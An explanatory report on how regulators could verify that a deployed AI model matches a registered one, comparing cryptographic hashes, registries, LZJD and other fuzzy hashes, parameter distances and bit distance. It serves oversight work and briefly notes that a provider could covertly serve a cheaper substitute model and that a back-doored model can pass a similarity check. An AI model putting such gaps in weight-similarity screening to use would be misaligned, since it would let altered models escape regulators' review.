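# Comparing Neural Network Weights to Verify a Model's Identity: File-Level, Parameter-Wise, Layer-Wise and Architecture-Aware Metrics

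## What is a regulator checking when it checks a model's identity?

Model identity verification means checking whether an AI model in use is the one that was registered, tested or approved earlier. The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, and rules that China issued in 2021 require companies to register recommendation algorithms, as Gao, Chen and Rahimi note in *AI Identification* (2026), a proposal for giving AI models official identifiers. A register entry is of little use unless an inspector can connect it to the software that is running. But developers usually change their models over time, retraining them on new data, correcting faults and shrinking them to save money. The inspector therefore has to compare the current model with the registered version, or anchor, and decide whether the difference is big enough to require a new review.

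### Weights, files and routine changes

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in that arithmetic that the network learns in training, and they determine the output for a given input. They are grouped into layers, which process the input one after another. Each layer's weights are stored in named arrays called tensors, such as the query matrix that a language model uses to work out which earlier words matter for the next one. A modest-sized language model has about 8 billion weights in a few hundred tensors.

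Software stores a model by serialising it, which means writing the weights to a file as a sequence of bytes in a fixed order and number format. Hugging Face's *safetensors* is a common file format. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of the header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the raw numbers follow. The header can also contain free-form notes and end with blank padding, so two files can hold identical weights but differ in their bytes.

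Each weight takes up a fixed number of bits, set by its number format. FP32 uses 32 bits, while BF16 uses 16 and covers the same range of magnitudes with fewer significant digits. An 8-bit format allows at most 256 values per weight, usually multiplied by a scale factor that a group of weights shares. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed every public language-model repository on Hugging Face. It found that BF16 took up most of the storage, but FP32 was used by the largest number of models, many of them small.

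After the first training, developers change models in a few standard ways:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more specific set of data. It tends to move a great many weights by a little.
- A low-rank adapter is a cheaper substitute for fine-tuning. The developer freezes the original weights and trains, for each chosen tensor, a pair of thin matrices whose product the software adds to that tensor. The pair can live in a file of its own, or the developer can merge it into the weights.
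- Quantisation rounds the weights to a format with fewer bits, say from BF16 to 8-bit integers.
- Pruning sets the weights that matter least to zero, or cuts out whole rows or layers.

Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, 99.64% of the total, and they think the true share is higher because some uploads lack the labels that would identify them as fine-tuned. A rule requiring new approval after any change to a model would therefore apply to nearly every language model on the site.

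### Four meanings of "the same model"

A regulator who asks whether a model is still the same could mean any of four things, and each needs its own instrument.

The strictest check is whether the file has the same bytes, which a regulator can test with a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, one of the functions in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Secure Hash Standard* (2012), turns a file of almost any size into a 256-bit digest, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same digest. An inspector can therefore compare two short digests instead of two enormous files. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists a version of this among its building blocks for treaties. Secure hardware would hash the weights and the code that runs them when evaluators test a model, then confirm that the hash is the same at deployment. The paper estimated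 that the technique needed another one to four years.

A matching hash makes it nearly certain that a checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of the weights, is the expected one, but it isn't evidence of how the checkpoint was produced. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) treats this gap as one of the field's open problems. An outsider can't expect to get the same bits by rerunning the training. The surrounding software can also change while the file stays identical, so Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, built a tool that checks both before a program loads the model.

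If exact identity is too strict, the regulator can check how close the current weights are to the registered ones. Wang and colleagues subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, from those of three fine-tuned versions of it, position by position. The differences clustered tightly around zero. They were much larger and more spread out for three models from the Mistral-7B-v0.3 family, which has almost the same architecture but a separate training history. These results suggest that closeness in weights can help distinguish a fine-tuned version of a model from a separately trained one, at least for ordinary fine-tuning.

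A different question is whether one model derives from another, however much it has changed since. This is called lineage, and it matters for licences and for deciding who is responsible for a model's origins. *modelDNA* (2026), a lineage tool that works from samples of the weights, builds on a method called HonestAGI, which tests whether a model was trained further from a known model or trained independently. HonestAGI computes one statistic per layer from attention matrices such as the query matrix, then correlates the results for two models. Unrelated pairs score roughly 0.3 to 0.7 and derived pairs above 0.9. The pattern across layers survives a good deal of further training, so it is useful for tracing lineage but a poor way for a regulator to detect heavy retraining.

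Last, the regulator may care only whether the model behaves the same. Customers who use a model through an online programming interface (API) can check only its behaviour, because they see only its outputs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a provider could advertise Llama-3.1-405B but serve the much smaller 70B version, or a heavily quantised copy, to cut costs, and that even subtle changes of this kind might affect safety. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes a method that identifies the model behind a coding agent by comparing 272 features of the agent's behaviour with reference samples from known models. Behavioural tests still give only statistical results, because the same model can act differently on two runs of the same task.

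The aims of lineage and behavioural auditing can conflict. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that designers of output-based fingerprints want them to stay stable under fine-tuning, while an auditor checking that a provider serves the advertised model needs a test that detects fine-tuning. Earlier work also found that such fingerprints fail to detect quantised substitutes.

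Some ordinary cases show how far the four answers can diverge:

| What happened after registration | Same bytes? | Close weights? | Derived? | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone saved the file again with a new note in the header | No | Yes, identical | Yes | Yes |
| The developer fine-tuned the model lightly | No | Usually | Yes | No, at least on some inputs |
| The developer rounded the weights from BF16 to 8 bits | No | Yes, after decoding both to a common format | Yes | Usually almost |
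| The operator loads an adapter from a separate file | Yes, for the registered file | Yes, for the registered file | Yes | No |
| A competitor trained a new model to imitate the outputs | No | No | Not through its weights | Similar |

Identical bytes guarantee identical weights, and very close weights are strong evidence of a common origin. Closeness is much weaker evidence of similar behaviour, because a small, targeted round of fine-tuning may change exactly the behaviour that the regulator approved. In the adapter case, the main file correctly passes the check because it is unchanged, so the check must also cover the adapter file to verify the whole model.

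### Bytes, structure, meaning

Digital forensics had terms for degrees of similarity long before anyone proposed registering AI models. *Approximate Matching* (Breitinger, White and colleagues, 2014), written for NIST, defines them. It treats approximate matching as a generalisation of hashing that gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of only 0 or 1. The algorithm extracts features from each file, and the score rises with the number of features the files share. Any two features either match exactly or do not match. Bytewise methods condense each file's features into a similarity digest, usually far smaller than the file, and then compare the digests.

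Whether an algorithm treats two files as similar depends on how much information about the meaning of the bytes its designer built in. Breitinger and colleagues distinguish three levels. Bytewise matching uses only the sequence of bytes. Syntactic matching also uses the internal structure of the file type. Their example is a network packet, whose layout follows an international standard, so a tool can compare source with source and destination with destination. Semantic matching interprets the content, as when a perceptual hash matches two pictures that look alike although their files have little in common. Methods at the higher levels give more specific results, but they require more computation and work on fewer kinds of file.

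The metrics for neural networks fall into the same order. File-level similarity is bytewise, and a program can compute it without identifying the file as a model. Parameter-wise distance is syntactic. To subtract one weight from another, the program has to read the header, locate each tensor and decode its number format, but it needs no information about what the tensor does. Layer-wise summaries are also syntactic but use coarser features. Architecture-aware comparison is closer to semantic because it uses the network's structure to decide which parts correspond. This matching is necessary because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in different orders. A comparison of behaviour would be fully semantic.

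Bytewise matching assumes that things people would call similar have similar encodings, an assumption that Breitinger and colleagues describe as "not universally valid". They want a margin of error or a confidence level to accompany the similarity measure, and they expect any threshold linking scores to a property people care about to come from experiment. They also note that approximate matching is good at flagging files that resemble known bad ones but much less good at clearing files that resemble known good ones, because a server program with a hidden back door looks almost exactly like the clean version. The same weakness affects a regulator who approves a model because it resembles one already approved.

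### The AI Identification proposal

In a February 2026 paper in the journal *Sustainability*, Gao, Chen and Rahimi propose combining five components: a fingerprint of the model, a cryptographic hash of the fingerprint, a registry, a way to prove possession of a registered model, and screening for change after deployment. They use the complete set of weights as the fingerprint because, they reason, different weights generally go with different behaviour.

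Registration begins with the developer, who serialises the weights into a string of bytes W and computes

H_w = SHA-256(W)

This 256-bit value, written as 64 hexadecimal characters, is the commitment. It fixes the exact weights without revealing them. Common toolkits write the same weights to disk in different ways, so Gao and colleagues require each publisher to settle on one export routine and keep to it. Otherwise identical models would get different hashes. A second hash ties the commitment to whoever registers it:

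AI-ID = SHA-256(issuer code ∥ H_w)

where ∥ means joining two strings end to end. One effect is that two companies registering the same open model would hold AI-IDs with no visible relation to each other.

People also need a label they can read. Gao and colleagues give the sample US-0000000A-GPT-4O-20250613-3F7X-K9 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its parts are the country, the owner's number, the model family, the version, the date, four characters derived from the end of H_w, and a two-character checksum for catching typing errors. The label is for registries, certificates and audit reports, and offers no cryptographic security.

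The developer then sends these identifiers and signed metadata to the authority, but keeps the weights. The authority checks the submission, signs a credential and enters the model in an append-only registry, a log in which nobody can silently rewrite old entries. Gao and colleagues prefer a blockchain with restricted membership but would accept any log with equivalent guarantees. Each entry has a test status of undecided, pass, fail or retired. A model must have a pass before it can be used in a regulated field. Finally, the developer embeds the credential in every copy of the model.

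Checkpoint verification happens later, at times the governing authority defines. A platform operator or another verifier looks up the registry entry and challenges the running system. The system responds with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that it matches the registered commitment without disclosing the weights. A valid proof establishes that the model is registered and unaltered. Gao and colleagues state explicitly that it does not establish that the model is safe or that its outputs are correct.

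An earlier paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), proposed IDs for instances of a system. An instance is roughly one user's chat session, so an investigator could use its ID to trace a scam call or a malfunctioning agent to the particular run that caused it. Each ID has one part for the system and one for the instance. The system part changes when the underlying model changes, and a fine-tuned system gets a new system identifier linked to the original. The scheme therefore provides more continuity across model updates than Gao and colleagues recognise when they dismiss it as session-level. However, it includes no way to measure change. The deployer, the organisation that runs the system, assigns the IDs, and an outsider has to take its word on whether the model has changed. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a more recent identity scheme for AI agents, adds a model hash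 and a version tag to the agent's record. This allows a check for an exact match but has no provision for a small change.

### Why screening needs a score

Gao and colleagues want the check to tolerate small changes. They compare the registered weights to the photograph on a driver's licence. The licence stays valid as the holder's face ages, and the holder needs a new one only after a substantial change in appearance.

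A hash does not distinguish small changes from large ones. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights in BF16, or about 128 billion bits. Flipping the last bit of one typical weight changes that weight by less than one per cent, and no user would notice. Yet the new SHA-256 digest will differ from the old one in about half of its 256 bits, as would the digest of an unrelated model. An inspector comparing two digests can tell that the files differ, but not by how much.

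The proposal therefore adds a graded score, the Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance (LZJD), which compares the sets of byte strings that a parsing rule finds in two files. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower means more alike, whereas higher means more alike on the scale that NIST's document recommends. While the score stays within a threshold, the model keeps its registered identity, even though its hash no longer matches. Above the threshold, the authority can require re-registration, order a further review or restrict deployment. Gao and colleagues suggest no numbers for the threshold and leave regulators or an organisation's own oversight body to set it by sector and risk. Because the weights stay with the developer, the proposal also allows a regulator to demand an attestation that the developer scored the model in service and not an older copy.

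They treat the score as a signal for governance decisions, not as a measure of behaviour, performance or safety. They also list changes that can affect the score while behaviour stays largely the same: serialisation format, numerical precision, checkpoint layout, quantisation, pruning and compression. These cover much of what developers routinely do to models, and it is unclear how many harmless updates would be sent for review if the score were used for screening.

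Gao and colleagues partly answer this by making LZJD optional. They call the framework "deliberately metric-agnostic" and say that an authority could substitute another structural comparison without altering the underlying identification architecture. They list three candidates in a single sentence: parameter-wise distance measures, layer-wise summaries and architecture-aware comparison techniques. They give no formula or worked example, and they don't explain what the registry would need to store for each. The last omission is the serious one, because the registry they describe stores hashes, and nobody can compute the distance between two sets of weights from their hashes.

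LZJD is untested in this role too. Gao and colleagues' paper includes no benchmarks for hashing, proof generation or similarity scoring, and they leave testing how the score responds to quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning to future work.

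## What does file-level similarity measure?

LZJD, the score Gao and colleagues propose for screening, measures how many short byte strings two files share. Edward Raff and Charles Nicholas introduced it in 2017 for sorting malicious software into families, where analysts often don't know in advance what features to look for.

### Similarity by compression

LZJD grew out of the idea that a compression program can measure similarity. A program such as zip shrinks a file by finding repetitions and storing them only once. If someone joins two unrelated files and compresses the result, it takes up about as much space as the two files compressed separately. If the files overlap, the program can reuse what it found in the first when it reaches the second, and the result is smaller. The normalised compression distance (NCD) turns that saving into a number:

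NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C(x) is the length of file x in bytes after compression, and xy is the two files joined end to end. A file compared with itself should score close to 0, because the second copy adds little to the compressed length. Two unrelated files should score close to 1. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) still presents NCD as the standard example of comparison by compression.

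The theory behind the formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. No program can compute this length for every string, so NCD uses an ordinary compressor instead. According to *Clustering by compression*, an early paper on the method, the theory for the ideal version does not carry over directly to this substitute. Raff and Nicholas (2017) report in *Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance, an Effective Alternative to Ssdeep and Sdhash* that NCD is slow, can exceed its supposed maximum of 1, and can change value when the two files swap places. They also report that it works poorly on high-entropy data, which look random and hardly compress.

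File size is another difficulty. Most applications of NCD have used fairly small files, and *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware* (2015) questions whether existing compressors meet the method's assumptions on large ones. The compressor gzip, for example, finds repeated data only within the previous 32 kilobytes. If an inspector joined two 16 GB model files, gzip could not match a weight in the second with its counterpart in the first.

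### How LZJD cuts up a file

Lempel-Ziv compressors build a dictionary of strings that have already appeared in the input. LZJD builds a simplified version of this dictionary and skips the compression. Its parser starts with a one-byte string at the beginning of the file. If the string is new, the parser adds it to a set and starts again at the next byte. If the string is already in the set, the parser lengthens it by one byte and checks again. The set therefore collects single bytes first, then longer and longer strings.

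Take a file of twelve bytes, with letters standing for byte values: ABCABCABCABC. The parser cuts it into seven substrings:

A | B | C | AB | CA | BC | ABC

Now suppose that the last byte changes from C to D. The parser cuts the new file into

A | B | C | AB | CA | BC | ABD

To compare two sets S and T, LZJD uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

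J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

The two files share six substrings out of eight distinct ones, so J = 6/8 = 0.75. The distance is 1 − J, or 0.25.

Changing the second byte instead does more damage. The parser then cuts ADCABCABCABC into

A | D | C | AB | CA | B | CAB

with one C left over, which adds nothing because C is already in the set. This file shares only five substrings out of nine with the original, for a similarity of 0.56 and a distance of 0.44. Both edits alter one byte in twelve. But the early edit also moves later cuts: the last five bytes, BCABC, are the same in both files, yet the parser divides them into BC and ABC in the original and into B, CAB and C in the edited version.

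Because the set holds each substring only once, repetitive stretches add little to it. *A New Burrows Wheeler Transform Markov Distance* (Raff, Nicholas and McLean, 2019) discusses files made of a single repeated byte, where the number of substrings grows only with the square root of the length. A million identical bytes yield about 1,400 substrings, whereas a million random bytes yield roughly 350,000. The score therefore depends mostly on the parts of a file that look random.

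### The digest

A large file produces too many substrings to store, so LZJD keeps a sample. It hashes every substring to an effectively random number and keeps the k smallest hashes. It applies the same hash function to both files, so a shared substring gets the same hash in each, and the overlap between the two samples gives an estimate of J. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, regardless of file size. Raff and Nicholas use k = 1,024, which gives an error of about 3%.

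At four bytes per hash, the LZJD digest takes up at most about 4 KB, so a registry could easily store it next to the SHA-256 commitment. Anyone comparing two files could then compute a distance from their LZJD digests, which is impossible with SHA-256 hashes. Gao and colleagues don't include such a digest in their registry entries.

The digest can miss a small edit. If a 16 GB file has about 3.7 billion substrings, as it would if its bytes were random, the digest samples one in 3.6 million. An edit that replaced 100,000 substrings with new ones, without changing how the rest of the file is cut, would have only about a 5% chance of changing the digest. Comparing SHA-256 hashes would still show that the file had changed.

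### The older fuzzy hashes

LZJD belongs to a group of tools known as fuzzy hashes or similarity digests. The most common are ssdeep, sdhash and TLSH, all of which the malware-scanning service VirusTotal uses, according to *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026). They work quite differently from one another:

- ssdeep slides a seven-byte window along the file, starts a new segment whenever the window meets a certain condition, and writes one character per segment. Its signatures are at most 64 characters long. Once more than 70 bytes of a file have changed, the score is always zero, according to *Fuzzy Hashing as Perturbation-Consistent Adversarial Kernel Embedding* (2018).
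- sdhash picks out statistically improbable segments and records them in Bloom filters, compact tables that can test whether an item is probably present. Its digest grows with the file, to about 2.5% of the file's size. A 16 GB model would need a digest of around 400 MB.
- *TLSH*, from the paper of the same name, counts patterns in every run of five bytes, sorts the counts into 128 buckets and records roughly how full each bucket is. The order of the file's contents makes little difference to the result.

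### Tests on ordinary files

Raff and Nicholas compared LZJD with ssdeep and sdhash on a standard forensic collection of 4,457 web pages, office documents, PDFs, text files and pictures, averaging 425 KB each. They used FRASH, an automated test suite for similarity digests, and multiplied the LZJD similarity by 100 to match the other tools' scale.

In one test, FRASH cut a fragment out of each file and searched the whole collection for its source. With fragments only 1% as long as the original, LZJD found the right source 98.5% of the time and sdhash 57.9%. ssdeep found none. In another test, FRASH inserted, deleted and replaced random bytes in 100 files and recorded how much change it took to push the score down:

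| Score reached | ssdeep | sdhash | LZJD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.005% of bytes | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.28% | 0.61% |
| 40 | 0.06% | 0.39% | 2.0% |
| 10 | Never recorded | 0.97% | 48.6% |

LZJD was also the fastest at comparing digests, taking 8 seconds to compare all pairs in the collection, against 32 for ssdeep and 497 for sdhash. LZJD took 141 seconds to create its digests, about twice as long as computing a SHA-1 hash of each file. On a separate set of 10,868 Windows malware files from nine families, assigning each file to its nearest neighbour's family was correct 98.0% of the time with LZJD, 60.2% with sdhash and 38.4% with ssdeep.

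The best of these results come from ranking files by similarity. When LZJD matched a 1% fragment to its source, the average score was only 1.3 out of 100, but that was enough because every other file in the collection scored lower. A regulator checking a registered model has only one anchor and one current version to compare, and so must interpret the score on its own. The noise test is closer to that situation, and its result is much less reassuring, because random changes to 2% of the bytes lowered the score to 40.

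Raff and Nicholas suggest reading the score as a rough lower bound on the percentage of bytes that two files share. The bound held for 84 of their 89 test results. All five exceptions came from a test that fills files with random bytes, which they describe as the worst case for LZJD.

The evidence is also limited by file size. Gao and colleagues cite this paper as showing that LZJD works across large binary files, but its largest files, disassembled malware, averaged 13.5 MB. A language model with 8 billion weights in BF16 is more than a thousand times larger, and Raff and Nicholas left comparisons between files of several gigabytes to future work.

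### Tests on executable programs

Jakobs, Mahr and colleagues (2025) judged the older tools much less favourably in *Bytewise approximate matching*, a study for the digital forensics conference DFRWS. They tested ssdeep, sdhash, TLSH and a fourth tool, MRSHv2, but not LZJD, on 6,201 Windows malware samples, about 3,100 Firefox releases, and system files from Windows and Linux. They checked whether the tools could separate malware from system files, recognise new versions of known software, and match a program on disk to the same program loaded in memory. They found the performance generally unsatisfactory in every scenario.

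TLSH was the best at recognising updated software, whereas ssdeep gave most system files a score of 0 against the same file in another release of the operating system. *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY* (2026) reports a similar advantage for TLSH, with a mean similarity of 0.277 between versions of the same software package and 0.002 between different packages.

But Jakobs and colleagues also found that TLSH can rate completely different files as similar. If the 128 buckets fill at random, the expected distance between two files is 208, which is a similarity of about 30 on their scale from 0 to 100. They warn that even a score of 50 may not indicate meaningful resemblance. Packed malware and ordinary Windows system files of similar length typically scored above 40. The choice of a TLSH threshold therefore has to account for this baseline.

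They also found a bug in sdhash that affected more than half of over 20,000 test inputs and inflated some scores to 100. It is unclear how many earlier evaluations the bug distorted. A regulator who adopts a similarity score would need to specify the exact program as well as the formula.

One experiment with similarity hashes is a fair analogy for retraining. When Windows loads an older 32-bit program at an unexpected address, it corrects the addresses written throughout the code. This leaves most of the bytes the same but makes small changes all over the file. The scores of ssdeep, sdhash and MRSHv2 fell sharply, and only TLSH performed well.

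### What should happen to model weights

There seem to be no published tests of LZJD, ssdeep, sdhash or TLSH on neural network weights. The most similar methods are hashes computed from the weights' values. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), a survey, describes one that Chen and colleagues designed for image-recognition networks. It selects the most important weights, computes a statistic from them and condenses it into a short code, so that copied models have similar codes. Computing such a hash requires interpreting the bytes as weights, so it provides little evidence about methods that don't interpret them.

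The way a file stores a weight still gives a rough idea of how LZJD should react. A BF16 number takes up two bytes. The high byte contains the sign and seven of the eight exponent bits, which set the number's rough size. The low byte contains the last exponent bit and all seven mantissa bits, which set its exact value within that range. A weight of about 0.02002 is A4 3C in hexadecimal, with the low byte first, as is usual in model files. The next larger BF16 number, about 0.02014, is A5 3C, so an increase of 0.6% changes one of the weight's two bytes.

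Fine-tuning makes small changes of this kind to many weights. A four-byte substring covers the equivalent of two weights, so it contains two low bytes, and a change to either one breaks the match. If 10% of the weights change at random, about 81% of these substrings stay the same. If half the weights change, only 25% do. When two sets are the same size and a fraction s of each is also in the other, their Jaccard similarity is s/(2 − s). That would be about 0.68 in the first case and 0.14 in the second, before allowing for chance matches.

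These estimates assume that the parser cuts both files in the same places. The twelve-byte example and the noise test both suggest that it won't. In the noise test, LZJD's score fell to 25, a similarity of 0.25, when random edits had altered 11% of the bytes. Changing the low byte in 22% of a BF16 file's weights would also alter 11% of its bytes, but the formula above predicts a similarity of 0.44 for that case. The comparison is loose, because office documents contain more repetition than weights do and FRASH also inserted and deleted bytes. Still, it suggests that an ordinary round of fine-tuning could lower the score a great deal.

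How far file-level similarity falls after fine-tuning depends on how many weights change in the saved file. BF16 is coarse, so an update smaller than half the gap to the next number disappears when the developer saves the weight. Very light fine-tuning might therefore leave most of the bytes unchanged. Bit distance, which counts changed bits weight by weight, can show whether it did for a particular pair of models.

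Other changes can break nearly every substring without changing how the model behaves. Suppose a developer converts a BF16 file to FP32. Every weight keeps the same value, but the file now has two zero bytes in front of each one, so A4 3C becomes 00 00 A4 3C. These extra bytes separate neighbouring weights, and most of the old four-byte substrings disappear. Rounding the weights to 8-bit integers rewrites the file completely.

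Saving the tensors in a different order does less harm because the byte strings inside each tensor survive. But the parser has a different set of strings in memory when it reaches them, so it cuts them differently. Raff and Nicholas observed a similar effect when they added random bytes to the front of files. Adding 4 KB to files that averaged 425 KB lowered the average score to 42. A longer note in a model's header might also have an effect out of proportion to its length, but this would need testing on real model files. Gao and colleagues require each publisher to keep to one export routine for the sake of the SHA-256 hash. This rule should prevent most accidental layout changes, but it can't help when the developer changes the precision on purpose.

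TLSH might err in the opposite direction and rate two separately trained models as similar. It records how often byte patterns occur and largely ignores where they are. Most weights in both models are usually close to zero, so their files may contain similar patterns in similar proportions.

### Similarity by chance

A low LZJD similarity is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated files would score. Their score would be above zero, since any two large files share many short strings. The following calculation is original and idealised, and assumes two unrelated 1 GB files of uniformly random bytes.

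There are 256 possible one-byte strings, 65,536 two-byte strings and about 16.8 million three-byte strings. The parser collects practically all of these from both files, which uses only about 50 million of the billion bytes in each. Nearly all the remaining bytes go into four-byte strings. The parser collects about 229 million of these, or 5.3% of the 4.3 billion possible. About 6 million more strings are five bytes long. Each file therefore yields a set of about 253 million substrings.

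The two sets have all the shorter strings in common, about 16.8 million. They also share some of the four-byte strings by luck: 5.3% of 5.3% of 4.3 billion, or about 12 million. The similarity is

J ≈ 29 million / (253 million + 253 million − 29 million) ≈ 0.06

So two files with nothing in common would have an LZJD of about 0.94 instead of 1. The same method gives quite different results for other sizes, three of which can be checked against Raff and Nicholas's random-byte test, where two otherwise random files shared a single block of about 16 KB.

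| Size of each file | Calculated similarity | Measured by Raff and Nicholas |
|---|---|---|
| 512 KB | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 2 MB | 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| 8 MB | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| 1 GB | 0.06 | Not tested |
| 16 GB | 0.24 | Not tested |

The baseline rises and falls as the files grow. At 1 GB the parser has only begun to collect four-byte strings, and the two files have few in common. At 16 GB each file contains about 58% of all possible four-byte strings, so they share a third of the possible total by chance. A similarity of 0.24 would then not be evidence of a relationship. It is also close to the 0.25 that LZJD gave documents after random edits to 11% of their bytes. If model files behaved like those documents, a moderately fine-tuned 16 GB model might score barely higher against its own anchor than an unrelated file would.

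The published program would probably do worse at this size. It represents each of the roughly 3.7 billion substrings by a 32-bit hash, and there are only 4.3 billion possible hashes, so different substrings would often get the same hash and appear to match. A version with 64-bit hashes would avoid the problem, but its digest would be twice as large.

Real weights are not uniformly random bytes, so none of these figures should go into a regulation. The high bytes of most weights take only a few values, which makes chance matches between strings of a given length more common but also leads the parser to collect longer strings, which match less often. Someone would have to measure the baseline on pairs of separately trained models, for each file size and number format. Raff, Aurelio and Nicholas (2019), in *PyLZJD*, suggest compressing some files as a quick check of whether LZJD suits a type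 of data. If the files barely shrink, the method is less likely to work. The low bytes of BF16 weights look almost random, so LZJD is less likely to work on that half of the file.

### The case for a cheap first screen

LZJD still has practical advantages for a regulator. It needs no information about the architecture, so the same program could process a language model, an image classifier or a future type of network. The digest stays the same size regardless of the model's size. At the speed Raff and Nicholas measured on one processor core, about 13 MB per second, a 16 GB model would take around 20 minutes, though the parser might slow down as its set of substrings grew. LZJD can also work on high-entropy data. It put compressed Android malware into the right one of 20 families 81% of the time, although those files look almost random.

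Gao and colleagues present the LZJD score as a conservative first filter that can trigger a closer examination, so a false alarm need only lead to a second look. A very high similarity would be useful here because it would show that most of the file is unchanged, as when a developer has retrained only a few tensors, though even a small edit can change the model's behaviour. A low similarity could come from fine-tuning, a change of number format or a swap to a different model, and LZJD cannot distinguish these cases. If routine updates regularly score near the chance level, the filter will send almost every model for closer examination, and the regulator will need a second metric that compares the weights as numbers.

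## How do parameter-wise distances work?

To compute a parameter-wise distance, software decodes both model files, pairs each weight in the current model with the weight at the same position in the anchor, and combines the differences into a single number. This avoids the parsing problem that makes LZJD hard to interpret, because a change to one weight does not affect how the program reads the next. There are several ways to combine billions of differences, and they can give very different impressions of the same change.

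### Four distances on four weights

Write the anchor's weights as a list w and the current model's weights as a list v. The usual measures are:

- Relative Euclidean distance, ‖v − w‖ / ‖w‖. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so this is the size of the change as a fraction of the size of the anchor. For a matrix, the same norm goes by the name Frobenius.
- Cosine similarity, (w · v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖), where w · v means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and is near 0 for unrelated lists with entries scattered around zero. Another name for it is parameter cosine similarity, or PCS.
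- The largest single change, max |vᵢ − wᵢ|.
- The number of changed weights, or their share of the total.

Suppose a model has only four weights, (0.50, −0.20, 0.10, 0.40), and retraining changes them to (0.51, −0.20, 0.09, 0.40). The differences are (0.01, 0, −0.01, 0). Their norm is √0.0002 ≈ 0.0141 and the anchor's norm is √0.46 ≈ 0.678, so the relative distance is about 2.1%. The dot product w · v is 0.464 and the two norms multiply to about 0.46408, so the cosine is about 0.9998. The largest change is 0.01, and two weights have changed.

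With four weights, an inspector can simply look at the whole list. With 8 billion, the inspector depends on the summary. The following figures are calculated for a model of that size with a typical (root-mean-square) weight of 0.02:

| Change to the model | Relative distance | Cosine | Largest change | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight moves by 0.01 | 0.000006 | 1.0000 | 0.01 | 1 |
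| Every weight moves by 0.01, up or down at random | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 8 billion |
| Every weight grows by 10% | 0.10 | 1.0000 | 10% of the largest weight | 8 billion |
| One 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix becomes all zeros | 0.046 | 0.9990 | The largest weight in that matrix | 17 million, or 0.2% |

The largest change is the same in the first two rows, although the first modification is trivial and the second would probably break the model. Relative distance separates the two, but it averages over the whole network, so setting a query matrix to zero gives the same 4.6% as changing every weight by about 4.6%. The count of changed weights ignores the size of each change, so the smallest possible change to every weight would look like a complete replacement.

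Cosine similarity ignores uniform scaling and is insensitive to small changes in the weights. For a change of relative size r in a direction unrelated to the anchor, the cosine is about 1 − r²/2. A registry that recorded it to two decimal places would show 1.00 for any such change below about 10%. Relative distance is easier to read in this range and needs no extra data.

### Counting bits

Much of the evidence about these differences in real models comes from research on file storage. In *ZipLLM*, the 2026 conference version of the Hugging Face study described earlier, Wang, Lan and colleagues wanted to save disk space by storing each fine-tuned model as its difference from the model it came from.

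They began with the plain subtraction described earlier, which separated fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B from Mistral models. They say many other models showed the same pattern, but they omitted those results for lack of space.

They then defined a measure of their own, bit distance:

D(w, v) = (1/n) Σ H(wᵢ, vᵢ)

Here n is the number of weights, and H is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between the stored forms of two weights. D is therefore the average number of differing bits per weight, which ranges from 0 for identical models to 16 in BF16.

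If the weights in the four-weight example are stored in BF16, changing 0.50 to 0.51 flips two bits and changing 0.10 to 0.09 flips five, so the bit distance is 7/4, or 1.75. Both weights moved by 0.01, so bit distance isn't proportional to the numerical change. The mismatch is greatest at powers of two. A weight that goes from about 0.03113 to 0.03125, the next BF16 number up, changes by 0.4% but flips nine of its 16 bits.

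These jumps mostly average out over billions of weights. Wang and colleagues computed distances between pairs of models in a set of 311 from four families (Llama-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and linked every pair whose distance was below a fixed threshold. The models formed dense groups by family, with few links between groups.

They also found that within a family, most of the differing bits were in the lower mantissa. The upper mantissa bits and the exponent bits changed much less often, and the sign almost never flipped. Between families, the differences were spread almost evenly over all 16 positions, apart from one or two exponent bits that differed slightly less often. This is roughly what chance would produce. If the sign and the seven mantissa bits of two unrelated weights agree half the time, those eight positions alone contribute about 4 to the bit distance.

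### A threshold of 4

Wang and colleagues simulated fine-tuning to choose a cut-off between related and unrelated models. They assumed that the original weights and the changes to them both follow bell curves centred on zero. They used standard deviations taken from real models, 0.015 to 0.05 for the weights and 0.00 to 0.02 for the changes. They estimated the average bit distance from 100,000 random samples because its sudden jumps make an exact formula difficult. The expected distance within a family was between 3.5 and 6, while pairs from different families scored above 6.

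Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 4 rather than the seemingly obvious 6 because 6 would merge Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, which they treat as separate families but which are only about 4 apart. They reported that the threshold of 4 classified pairs as related or unrelated with 93.5% accuracy.

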